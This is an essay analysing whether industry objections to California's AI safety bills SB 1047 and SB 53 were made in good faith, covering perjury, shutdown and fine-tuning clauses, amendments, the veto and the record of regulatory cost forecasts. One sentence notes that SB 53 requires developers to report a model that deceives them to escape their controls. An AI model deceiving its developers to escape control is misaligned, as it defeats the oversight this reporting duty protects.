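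Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but focused on what the officer had to swear to. The certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the catastrophic harms that the model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them. These are judgments, and officers might fear that a prosecutor would treat the omission of some remote danger as a lie. Their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. The firm cited research on financial disclosure which found that analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much.

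This argument concerns how cautious people behave under a criminal statute, and it doesn't depend on anyone going to jail by mistake. It is strongest for an officer who knew of a remote risk and omitted it as too unlikely to mention. It doesn't apply to an officer who never thought of the risk, because the firm had accepted that perjury requires knowledge of the facts. Brookings reported a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. In August, legislators removed the perjury penalty but kept California's ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference.

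### The claim that the shutdown duty would end open-source release

The claim about the duty to be able to shut a model down is the hardest of the four to judge. The June 5 text applied the duty to copies held by the original developer or a data-center operator, but exempted models released under licenses that anyone can accept without negotiating. CalChamber complained that this exemption was needlessly hard to interpret. Committee staff agreed that the definition needed simplifying, and on June 20 the Assembly replaced it with a list. "Full shutdown" now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

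The new wording was shorter but less clear. Suppose a company publishes a covered model and a stranger downloads it. The stranger's copy is a covered model, and the second item on the list isn't limited to models the developer controls, so the company would apparently need the power to switch off a copy it cannot reach. But the bill also defined an unmodified copy as a "covered model derivative", and the third item covers only derivatives the developer controls, so the company would not have to be able to switch off the stranger's copy.

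Ordinary legal reasoning supports both readings. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect, and if the second item covered every copy, the limit in the third would do nothing for unmodified copies. But the drafters wrote "controlled by a developer" in the third item and not in the second, and a court could treat that difference as deliberate.

Fei-Fei Li made her objection after the June 20 change, so the ambiguity Brookings saw in her case comes from the amended wording. Brookings noted that critics had also misdescribed earlier versions, which were clearly limited to models under the developer's control. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz cited the definition and argued that the duty covered every covered model "whether in the control of the developer or not", which was a defensible reading of the wording.

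Wiener's own statements about the clause fail the test. On July 1 he wrote that the recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear". On August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had criticized the bill, that it "is clear" that the duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession. He probably described his intention correctly, since the committee's staff understood the clause the same way. But the text became clear only later that month, when legislators inserted "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model".

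Other parts of Andreessen Horowitz's argument about shutdown were weaker. The firm claimed that every developer would have to build a "kill switch" into its model, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But the thresholds were based on computing power and money, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has a budget for it. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch built into a model. Committee staff had explained in June that the new definition let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model.

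Even with the shutdown question settled, a separate clause would have barred developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a modified version, could cause a catastrophe. The bill's campaign explained in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably finding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. That condition is harder to meet for a published model because people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, as Brookings reported. A critic would have been right to say that the bill would prevent some open releases, but would have needed to cite this clause.

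### The claim that the bill covered startups

This claim was more accurate before June 5. Until then, the unclear benchmark clause could bring a model under the bill based on its expected performance, so the bill could have covered a small company that found a cheap way to build a capable model. The June 5 text removed that clause and added the $100 million minimum.

Two weeks later, Midha argued that as algorithms improved, models using far less computing power would match today's largest, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". This objection applied to the deleted clause, since the June 5 text exempted any model that used less than 10^26 operations, no matter how capable it was. When the interviewer raised the $100 million amendment, which was part of the same revision, Midha replied that nobody could say which costs counted toward it. That complaint was fairer,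 because the bill valued computing power at market prices but left the assessment to the developer.

Wiener replied on July 1 that startups were not covered, since "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". Earlier in the same letter he had described the scope more accurately, as including developers who "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". The June 20 text had added this second way of being covered, with no minimum cost. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the missing minimum, and its reading was more accurate on this point than Wiener's short version.

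In practice the gap was narrow at first. Fine-tuning counted only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the main threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would cost about $30 million. Few startups spend that much modifying someone else's model, though the cost would fall as computing got cheaper.

The gap could also have widened without a legislative vote, because from 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the fine-tuning threshold. Committee staff had already given a reason to lower it. By OpenAI's account, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at about 13 trillion tokens. If so little fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe, the Division might reasonably have set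 a much lower threshold, and no minimum cost would have protected small firms.

Andreessen Horowitz overstated its case when it claimed that the bill had no guardrails on the power to set thresholds. The June text required the thresholds to reflect scientific evidence and target the riskiest models. But the underlying worry was sound, and the $10 million minimum added in August addressed it.

The firm's broader claim was wrong. It wrote that anyone who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law", reasoning that the bill set no threshold for derivatives. But the duties applied to a "developer", which the June 20 text defined as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one with enough computing power to pass the threshold. A startup that adapted a published model with less computing power had no duties, and the original developer remained responsible for the adapted version.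 Brookings also traced the firm's mistake to the definition of "developer".

Two of the firm's figures do not support its argument either. It reported that three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but it counted the computing power used in all of their training, while the threshold applied only to fine-tuning. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from a small company. It also argued that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing startups that had raised that much from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

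### Why people misdescribe bills

Some of these errors look like honest misreading. Midha's argument about the threshold would have been reasonable a month earlier, and legislators were changing the bill every few weeks. Midha also urged listeners to read the bill, which someone who wanted to hide its contents would be unlikely to do. This is only mild evidence of good faith, since Midha added that most people had not had a chance to read it.

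Lawyers have another reason to read a bill pessimistically: companies pay them to work out what a hostile prosecutor could argue. The Andreessen Horowitz letter, which the firm's chief legal officer signed, reads like that kind of advice. It cites section numbers and often acknowledges the more likely reading before describing the worse one. This can be sound advice for a client, but it can also mislead a founder who takes it as a description of what the bill does.

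Campaigners also shorten claims until the qualifications disappear. Andreessen Horowitz could defend a claim close to "An officer who knowingly omits a serious risk might face a perjury charge," but Y Combinator's version went much further. Supporters also dropped qualifications. Wiener left out fine-tuning, and he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But according to the committee's summary of the June 20 text, an imminent risk to public safety was enough for a suit. Brookings thought the power was even broader and covered the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic wanted removed.

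The opponents' errors made the bill look harsher than it was, and Wiener's made it look milder. Strategic speakers would produce that pattern, but so would sincere ones who were less careful about checking readings that suited their side. Comparing a claim with the bill's text on a given date can prove that the claim was inaccurate then, but it can't show whether the speaker knew, which is why misdescribing a clause had a likelihood ratio of only 2 in the earlier illustration.

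Repeating a claim after a correction is stronger evidence of strategic opposition, provided that the correction was right and identified the clause. After Wiener's letter, Andreessen Horowitz dropped the claim about proof and narrowed its perjury objection. It kept the shutdown objection, which Wiener had called false, but the bill's wording gave it reason to. CalChamber has the weakest record here because it repeated the guarantee claim in October. Even that could be careless reuse of old text, and a legislator could ask the chamber which clause it had in mind.

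Whether the author amended a clause doesn't reliably show whether the complaint about it was accurate. The August amendments changed all four disputed clauses, but opponents had found a real defect in only two of them, shutdown and fine-tuning. The best-known complaints about the other two were false. Some of the worst defects drew little attention from industry because they made the bill weaker. Committee staff found in June that a developer might escape most duties by copying its model onto different hardware, since the copy would count as an exempt "derivative". They also found that a company training a model on its own computing cluster might not count as a developer at all.

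## Does the objector say what would satisfy it, and accept it when offered?

An objector can describe a bill accurately and still be using the complaint to stop it. The second test is whether the objector says what it wants in place of the text it dislikes, and whether it changes its position once legislators provide that.

Asking for changes is easy, so a request that nobody has granted is weak evidence of good faith. A change of position is also weak evidence if the objector never said what it wanted, since it may have given up on beating the bill. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the odds of strategic opposition triple if the objector declines an amendment that fixes the stated fault, but only halve if it accepts.

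### Kinds of alternative

Legislators can most easily test an objector when it supplies replacement wording or an exact figure. In July 2024, Anthropic asked that SB 1047 cover modifications to someone else's model only if they cost more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, so it was clear what granting the request would involve.

An objection is harder to use when it doesn't propose a remedy. In March 2024 a coalition of eight associations led by CalChamber (2024) objected that SB 1047 did not explain what it meant to "operate" a computing cluster, since the owner of the hardware, the owner of the software and the customer renting the cluster might all qualify. That was a fair point, but the coalition proposed no definition. A drafter would have had to guess at one, and the coalition could then have rejected it.

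Some objectors ask for a different measure, usually a federal law. Applying the test to them means checking which bills they supported in Congress and what those bills would have required.

The weakest alternative an objector can offer is delay. The March coalition thought it would make "far more sense" to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, finish its work before considering safety plans tied to its standards. Waiting can be sensible, but the objector should name the event that would end the wait. The coalition gave no date, and standards bodies rarely finish their work. Anthropic also thought detailed rules were premature, but it told the governor in August that they might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established, so its position can be checked in 2027.

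### When the alternative is itself a tactic

A company that wants no law has good reason to offer alternatives, because refusing outright looks bad. It can propose a change that would remove the bill's substance, or make its support depend on something that cannot happen.

A reader can tell whether an alternative would empty a bill by listing the duties that would remain and checking which ones the objector doesn't already perform. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have stopped the state from prescribing what a safety plan contained. Developers would still have had to publish a plan, follow it and describe it honestly, which Anthropic said it was already doing. But Anthropic also proposed that a developer should share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model. That would have put Anthropic at real risk, and the chamber's coalition was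 attacking the same idea at the time. The proposal would therefore have made the bill much lighter without emptying it.

A long list of conditions can also work as a refusal. Anthropic asked for fifteen changes, six major and nine minor, and promised its support only if legislators made all of them. Legislators seldom accept every item on a list that long, so the promise committed the company to less than it appeared to. The company's response after it got some of the changes is better evidence of whether it objected in good faith.

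### Anthropic's list and the August amendments

In August 2024 legislators removed the perjury penalty, dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, greatly narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm, and set a $10 million minimum for modified models. Anthropic had asked for all four changes. Legislators kept the customer checks for data-center operators, which Anthropic had wanted to remove; the 72-hour deadline, which it had wanted to extend; and most of the whistleblower provisions, which it had wanted to narrow.

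Some of the concessions were incomplete. Anthropic pointed out to the governor that another agency had inherited some of the Division's powers and could now issue binding requirements for auditors. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Even so, Anthropic judged that companies like itself could probably manage the burden, and wrote that its worries about innovation had been "greatly reduced".

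Anthropic's own conditions did not commit it to supporting the bill, since it got only about half of the changes it had requested. Its cautious approval therefore fits good faith better than strategy, though it did not ask Newsom to sign. A skeptic could answer that Anthropic had won the changes that benefited it most, but a good-faith objector may also care most about the faults that harm it most.

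The amendments that satisfied Anthropic did not satisfy Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who said they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Whether an objector accepts an amendment is a test of good faith only if that objector asked for it.

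### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21, the same day Anthropic wrote to the governor. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. That was very nearly true. OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety plans and its Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state being in charge of them.

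OpenAI did name federal bills that it supported, which many advocates of federal action do not do. By its own description, one gave Congress's backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing and a third funded AI education. None of the three, as described, would have required a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan. OpenAI therefore offered federal regulation of frontier models as the alternative without pointing to a federal bill that would regulate them. Anthropic also thought the federal government might, in theory, handle national-security risks best, but it doubted that Congress would act in time.

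OpenAI's letter accepted that states could legislate on biased hiring, deepfakes and infrastructure. This counts in the company's favor, because it was objecting to state regulation of frontier models and not to every state AI law. How it acts on state AI bills that don't cover frontier models can show whether it meant this.

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, applied a similar test in an open letter. They praised Anthropic for raising specific concerns and suggesting changes, and criticized OpenAI for resisting regulation after its chief executive had publicly supported it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. They were not neutral, having left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its commitment to safety, but readers can check the contrast against the two companies' letters.

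Google registered its position on SB 1047 as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered its position as "concerns". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that later supported SB 53, says Google argued that the bill would burden developers and that state oversight risked fragmenting regulation. Amendments could reduce the burden, but only Congress could prevent the fragmentation. Summaries like this are a poor substitute for the letters. For example, the institute also reports that OpenAI objected to SB 1047's third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but OpenAI made neither complaint in its letter to Wiener.

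Meta's objections were more concrete. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. By August legislators had amended the bill so that developers had to consider guidance that had not yet been written, rather than follow it. That month Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Meta shared Wiener's goals but called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", meaning hard to mark up with corrections. Meta declined to discuss the August amendments.

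Anthropic had marked up the same bill a few weeks earlier, so the task was possible. But Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to modify, and a developer that releases models this way may find that no amendment would resolve its concern about liability for modified copies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which have a similar interest in open models, were more hopeful. They wrote to Wiener on August 8 that they supported the bill's goals and saw "significant room" for improvement. If critics with less money at stake thought the open-source problem had a solution, Meta should at least have been able to explain why there was none.

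### What the trade groups asked for and what they got

CalChamber claimed in August 2024 that no amount of clarification could repair SB 1047. That claim can be checked against its March letter. By August, legislators had dealt with at least five of the letter's complaints, which concerned the benchmark clause, the exemption that required a judgment before training, the duty to adopt all federal and industry guidance, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, though some of the Division's powers survived elsewhere.

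In its August alert, CalChamber wrote that the vast majority of its core concerns remained, and named only perjury and the timing of training as examples of concerns the amendments had "touched on". Three large concerns certainly remained: liability for other people's misuse, the duties on data-center operators, and the use of computing power to decide which models the bill covered. All three had been in the March letter, so the chamber had not invented new complaints as legislators removed the old ones. That is some evidence of its sincerity, although it gave too little credit for what had changed.

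The chamber's position on coverage was nearly impossible to satisfy. It objected that a threshold based on size would miss small dangerous models, and that the bill would hurt startups. It had also rejected the clause based on a model's performance as too vague. A precise measure of dangerous capability might have answered all these objections, but neither the chamber nor anyone else in the debate offered one.

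Other opponents admitted that they were not bargaining. In a joint letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024), the signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith, but told Newsom that these could not change the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated the development of models and not their misuse. The signatories may have been sincere. A legislator who receives such a letter would do better to debate the principle than to keep offering amendments.

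A general objection can also outlast particular versions of a bill. In a May 8 letter published by the software association SIIA (2024), the coalition opposed the April 30 version with the same sentence it had used in March, saying that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level".

### The veto and what would have cured it

A governor who vetoes a bill is also an objector, so the test applies to his reasons. Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, ignored whether the model was being used in a risky setting, and lacked an empirical basis. He rejected the argument that California had no role, and wrote that a "California-only approach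 may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. This directly rejected OpenAI's main argument, although OpenAI got the veto it wanted.

Newsom then convened an expert working group on frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, dealt with transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation, and which developers to cover. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law.

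If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the reasons he gave, SB 53 should have addressed them all, but it addressed only some. It drew on an expert report, relied on disclosure where SB 1047 had set standards of care, and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions every year. It did not address his first complaint, that SB 1047 focused on large models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so it concentrated on the biggest developers even more than SB 1047 had. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that the strictness of SB 1047's duties had mattered more to him than its focus on large models.

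### Who still opposed a narrower bill

Legislators repeatedly scaled back SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its September analysis that they did so "to address opposition concerns". They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the bill covered, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred local governments from passing their own rules on frontier models.

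The requirement for outside audits changed the most erratically. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly audits to SB 1047, starting in 2028. According to The Decoder, the August text started them in 2026. SB 53 put them off until 2030, and then legislators deleted them, even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation.

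Anthropic still preferred federal rules but supported SB 53, writing that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill it eventually endorsed, so it was partly endorsing terms it had helped to shape.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear among the registered supporters or opponents, but their associations do. TechNet, which represents Google, registered as "oppose unless amended" along with CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before.

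CalChamber's change of label is informative. It had fought SB 1047 without conditions, but a year later, in a joint letter with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, it thanked legislators for "meaningful improvements" and listed what it still wanted. The groups made one exact request, that companies get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Other requests were harder to satisfy. The groups called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive without naming a fair amount, though $1 million was the new bill's maximum and the fine depended on the severity of the violation. They also asked for flexibility on the 15-day deadline because companies might not have all the facts in time, but the bill already let developers file a corrected report later.

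The groups also used the working group's findings selectively. They quoted its warning against thresholds based on a developer's size and argued that SB 53 should cover smaller companies with powerful models. They opposed special whistleblower rules for AI, although the working group had suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of risky but legal conduct.

Some of the cuts left parts of the bill with little effect. An earlier version would have required developers to report certain dangers before they caused harm. Under the final text, a developer that discovers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) must report it as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press called this a change from an early warning system to "post-disaster documentation". That slightly overstates the change,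 because developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

The public record does not show who asked for each cut. Wiener did not answer the San Francisco Public Press's request for his correspondence with industry, and legislative officials withheld it, citing an exemption in the state's open-records law. Without those documents, the test can only compare an objector's public requests with the final text, so it would miss a company that makes most of its demands in private.

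### OpenAI's proposal of August 2025

On August 12, 2025, a month before the final vote on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had written to Newsom. It had stopped arguing that the state should leave frontier models alone, and now asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also asked the state to spare small developers from duties designed for large ones, the opposite of what CalChamber wanted.

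This was a better alternative than the one in 2024 because California could adopt it. But OpenAI had recently committed to working with the federal center and had signed the EU code, and either step might have made it compliant from the first day. OpenAI described the federal commitment as evaluating models for national-security risks, and its description included no duty to publish a safety framework for Californians or protect employees who reported violations. Accepting the proposal might therefore have relieved OpenAI of most of SB 53 while leaving the law in place for competitors that had made neither commitment. The request may still have been sincere, since a company under several regimes has good reason to avoid duplicate paperwork.

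SB 53 granted a narrower version. The state's Office of Emergency Services may recognize federal laws, regulations or guidance as a way to comply if they are at least as strict as SB 53 and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither a voluntary agreement nor a European code obviously qualifies. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law a positive step, according to Fortune (2025). These statements are weak evidence because neither company had endorsed the bill while its support could have helped, and it is easy to praise a law that already exists.

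### AB 2013 and the price of agreement

The test is simpler to apply to AB 2013, the 2024 law on training data. CalChamber stopped opposing it once legislators had reduced the detail the bill required, which suggests that the chamber did not refuse to settle on SB 1047 out of habit.

The test doesn't show whether the concession was a good one. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish documents about data, such as lists of sources and licenses, from access to the data itself. AB 2013 requires only documents, in which developers must disclose, among other things, where their data came from, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. Shen and colleagues argue that this is too little for many of the purposes behind such laws, and that outsiders can hardly verify the disclosures by studying a finished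 model.

The amendment explains only part of that weakness. A description of each dataset would have told readers more, but outsiders could not have checked it either. So the chamber's objection reduced the detail in a law that would have been difficult to enforce anyway.

The table sets the requests beside what followed. For the veto, the concession is the bill that replaced SB 1047.

| Objector and bill | Request | Concession | Later position |
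|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Fifteen changes, several with exact figures | About half | Judged that benefits probably exceeded costs |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Federal regulation instead | None that a state could make | Opposed |
| CalChamber, SB 1047 | Many complaints, few remedies | At least five complaints met | Opposed |
| Newsom, SB 1047 | Scope based on risk, and an empirical basis | Expert report and lighter duties, with a similar scope | Signed SB 53 |
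| CalChamber, SB 53 | 60 days to correct violations, smaller fines, wider coverage | Maximum fine cut by 90% during the session, no correction period | "Oppose unless amended" |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | Federal agreement or EU code counts as compliance | State may recognize federal rules that are at least as strict | No endorsement, then praise after signing |
| CalChamber, AB 2013 | Less detailed disclosure | High-level summaries | Opposition withdrawn |

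### A better bill can still be a bad one

An objector who stays opposed after winning amendments may be right to do so. An improved bill may still not be worth passing, and a critic who asked for ten changes has not promised to support the bill after getting three.

On August 19, 2024, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats, told the Assembly speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements" to the bill, and they singled out the new public reporting requirement (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They would also have supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster for researchers. They still opposed the bill because the tests and standards it depended on were immature and they feared it would push developers away from open release. They favored federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons. They also said they had defended California's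 privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption, so they were not hostile to state law in general.

A critic can even rationally oppose a bill they think is slightly better than nothing. Suppose they value the amended bill at 2, no law at 0, and a well-designed bill next year at 6. If they see a 40% chance that defeating this bill would lead to the better one, waiting has an expected value of 2.4, so it makes sense to oppose the bill. At 30%, the expected value is 1.8, and they should support it. Two sincere people can therefore agree about every clause and still take opposite sides because they expect different things from next year's legislature. This calculation leaves out the harm that could occur during the wait, which is what supporters of SB 1047 worried about most.

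Three things help distinguish a critic like this from one that keeps changing its demands: its remaining objections were there from the start, it describes the amendments accurately, and it can describe a bill it would support. Lofgren and Eshoo did well on accuracy and on describing a bill they would support. The three parts of SB 1047 they praised all reappeared in some form in SB 53. CalChamber did well on raising its objections from the start, but it described no acceptable frontier bill in 2024. Its conditional position on SB 53 a year later is the best evidence that such a bill might exist.

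Legislators can get clearer answers by asking for a commitment before they amend. Anthropic volunteered one, but only for the case in which legislators made every change it requested. A bill's author could ask which of the requested changes would move the objector to neutral and which to support. For SB 53, someone could have asked the chamber what maximum fine it considered proportionate, and whether it would withdraw its opposition if legislators adopted that figure and the 60-day correction period.

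## Do claims that a rule is impossible or ruinous come true?

Many objections to AI bills are forecasts that nobody will be able to comply with a rule, or that complying will cost so much that companies will fail or move away. Nobody can check these forecasts by reading the bill, and an amendment may remove the rule before anyone finds out whether they were right. The third test is to restate the claim as a dated prediction while the bill is under debate, then look up the result once the law applies.

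### Writing the prediction down

CalChamber's 2024 warning that SB 1047 could have a "potentially devastating impact" on AI could never be proved wrong, because it had no date and no measure of devastation. A legislator could have asked the chamber for four details:

1. The version of the bill that the forecast is about.
2. The outcome, with a threshold that a stranger could apply.
3. The date by which it will happen.
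4. Where the figures will come from.

An objector might have answered, "If the August text becomes law, at least two of the ten California companies that spend the most on training models will move their headquarters out of the state by the end of 2027, according to their public filings." Objectors who think this threshold is unfair can propose another, but if they reject every threshold, they have expressed a worry that may deserve a hearing but shouldn't count as a forecast.

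When the date arrives, the legislator marks the prediction as borne out, not borne out, or untestable. A prediction is untestable if the rule never applied, hasn't applied yet, or changed too much in the meantime, or if nobody collected the figures.

Most mistakes in judging whether these warnings came true happen because the rule changed. Regulators and legislators often soften a rule between the first warning and the day it takes effect, so the forecast and the outcome concern different rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes the usual sequence in US environmental regulation. An industry warns of bankruptcies and lost jobs, the agency delays and perhaps weakens the rule, compliance turns out to be cheap, and people cite the case as another false alarm. But the industry's figure might have been about right for the original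 rule on the original date. The paper cites research on twelve federal rules, which found that agencies had made cost-saving changes to all twelve while developing them.

People could make the same mistake with California's SB 53. Legislators narrowed it repeatedly before passing it, and it never contained SB 1047's shutdown duty. If SB 53 proves easy to comply with, that would be weak evidence about whether the 2024 warnings about SB 1047 were right.

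A warning that succeeds in stopping a rule is also never tested. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody will find out whether it would have been as devastating as opponents warned. Economists can study only the rules that survived the objections, and those may well have been cheaper on average than the rules that didn't.

### The record of cost forecasts

Harrington and colleagues compared cost forecasts made before a rule applied (ex ante estimates) with costs measured afterwards (ex post estimates) for 25 rules, most of them US environmental and workplace-safety rules. They called a forecast accurate if the measured cost fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

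The agencies overestimated total costs for 12 of 25 rules, underestimated them for 2 and were accurate for 5. The evidence was inconclusive for the other 6. (The paper's abstract gives 6 underestimates, but its results show 2.) *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the version published a year later, found that the agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 of 28 rules and underestimated them for 3.

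The forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing one ton of a pollutant, were much less biased, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace-safety agency, OSHA, overestimating about as often as they underestimated. Much of the error in total costs came from misjudging how much a rule would change. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million, and the measured total is $10 million. Each plant may have complied for half the price, or half the plants may have ignored the rule while the rest spent exactly $200,000 each. Only the first case shows that the agency overestimated the cost of complying. Industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many plants had not fully complied.

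Later work supports a weaker version of the conventional view that forecasts run high. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reviewed nine new case studies containing 34 comparisons and found that forecasts tended slightly to overestimate both costs and benefits. Researchers had proposed most of the cases, so the sample may not be typical. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. Only a few of the studies measured total cost, so they add little evidence on whether forecasts run high or low. But they show that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected.

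These reviews also overlap. Fraas and colleagues point out that a 2005 government review of 18 EPA rules relied on the paper by Harrington and colleagues for 9 of them. The review and the paper are therefore not two independent confirmations.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts by government agencies. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own forecasts because companies might inflate them strategically, but they describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that looked at both agency and industry forecasts. The EPA's forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26% below the reported figure to 156% above it, and industry overestimated by somewhat more. The study used spending totals for whole sectors, so it is hard to connect the forecasting errors to any particular rule.

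In 1990 Congress limited sulfur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade emission permits, so the price of a permit roughly measures the cost of removing one more ton. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits cost about $75 in 1997 and about $150, a tenth of the highest estimate, when Harrington and colleagues wrote. Equipment for cleaning exhaust gases removed about 95% of the sulfur, compared with the 80% to 85% forecasters had assumed, and some plants could burn far more low-sulfur coal than expected. Luck also helped, since railroad deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

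Congress ordered oil refiners to use growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from grasses, wood and crop waste. Refiners objected, correctly, that almost none was for sale. For 2012 the EPA required 8.65 million gallons, and producers registered about 20,000. The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 requirement. The EPA also underestimated the costs of the wider biofuel program. Morgenstern reports that prices for biofuel credits in 2013 exceeded the agency's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%, partly because it had not allowed for delays in developing advanced fuels. Speculation probably raised those prices, but average prices also implied costs well above the forecast.

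The utilities underestimated their own ability to adapt when they made their forecasts. The refiners needed a product that another industry had to supply, and anyone could check whether it was for sale. Two cases can't prove a pattern, but they suggest giving more weight to a claim that a rule is infeasible when compliance depends on suppliers that don't exist yet.

A failed forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster was insincere. Agencies that would pay none of the compliance costs still overestimated them for half the rules in the published sample. If good-faith objectors' forecasts proved too high 50% of the time and strategic opponents' forecasts 90% of the time, one failed forecast would raise the probability of strategic opposition from 50% to 64%. Three failures would raise it to 85% if they were independent, but they may not be, because an advance that makes one rule cheap to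 follow often makes similar rules cheap too.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

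Altman's threat does not count as a failed prediction, because it concerned a draft that EU lawmakers changed before they enacted the law in 2024. It also applied only if compliance proved impossible. His retreat within two days is more informative. A company that had worked out that it could not comply would probably not have dropped the point so quickly, so Altman was more likely bargaining over the draft than reporting a decision.

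OpenAI warned in 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California because of SB 1047. The bill was vetoed, so the prediction can't be tested, but its logic was weak. As Wiener replied, the bill applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it stopped serving Californians. The warning makes more sense for people than for companies, since an engineer or founder might prefer a state with a friendlier reputation.

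Companies sometimes carry out the threats they make when opposing a bill. In 2023 Meta warned that it would remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada if Parliament made platforms pay publishers for it. Parliament passed the law in June, and Meta began blocking news in August.

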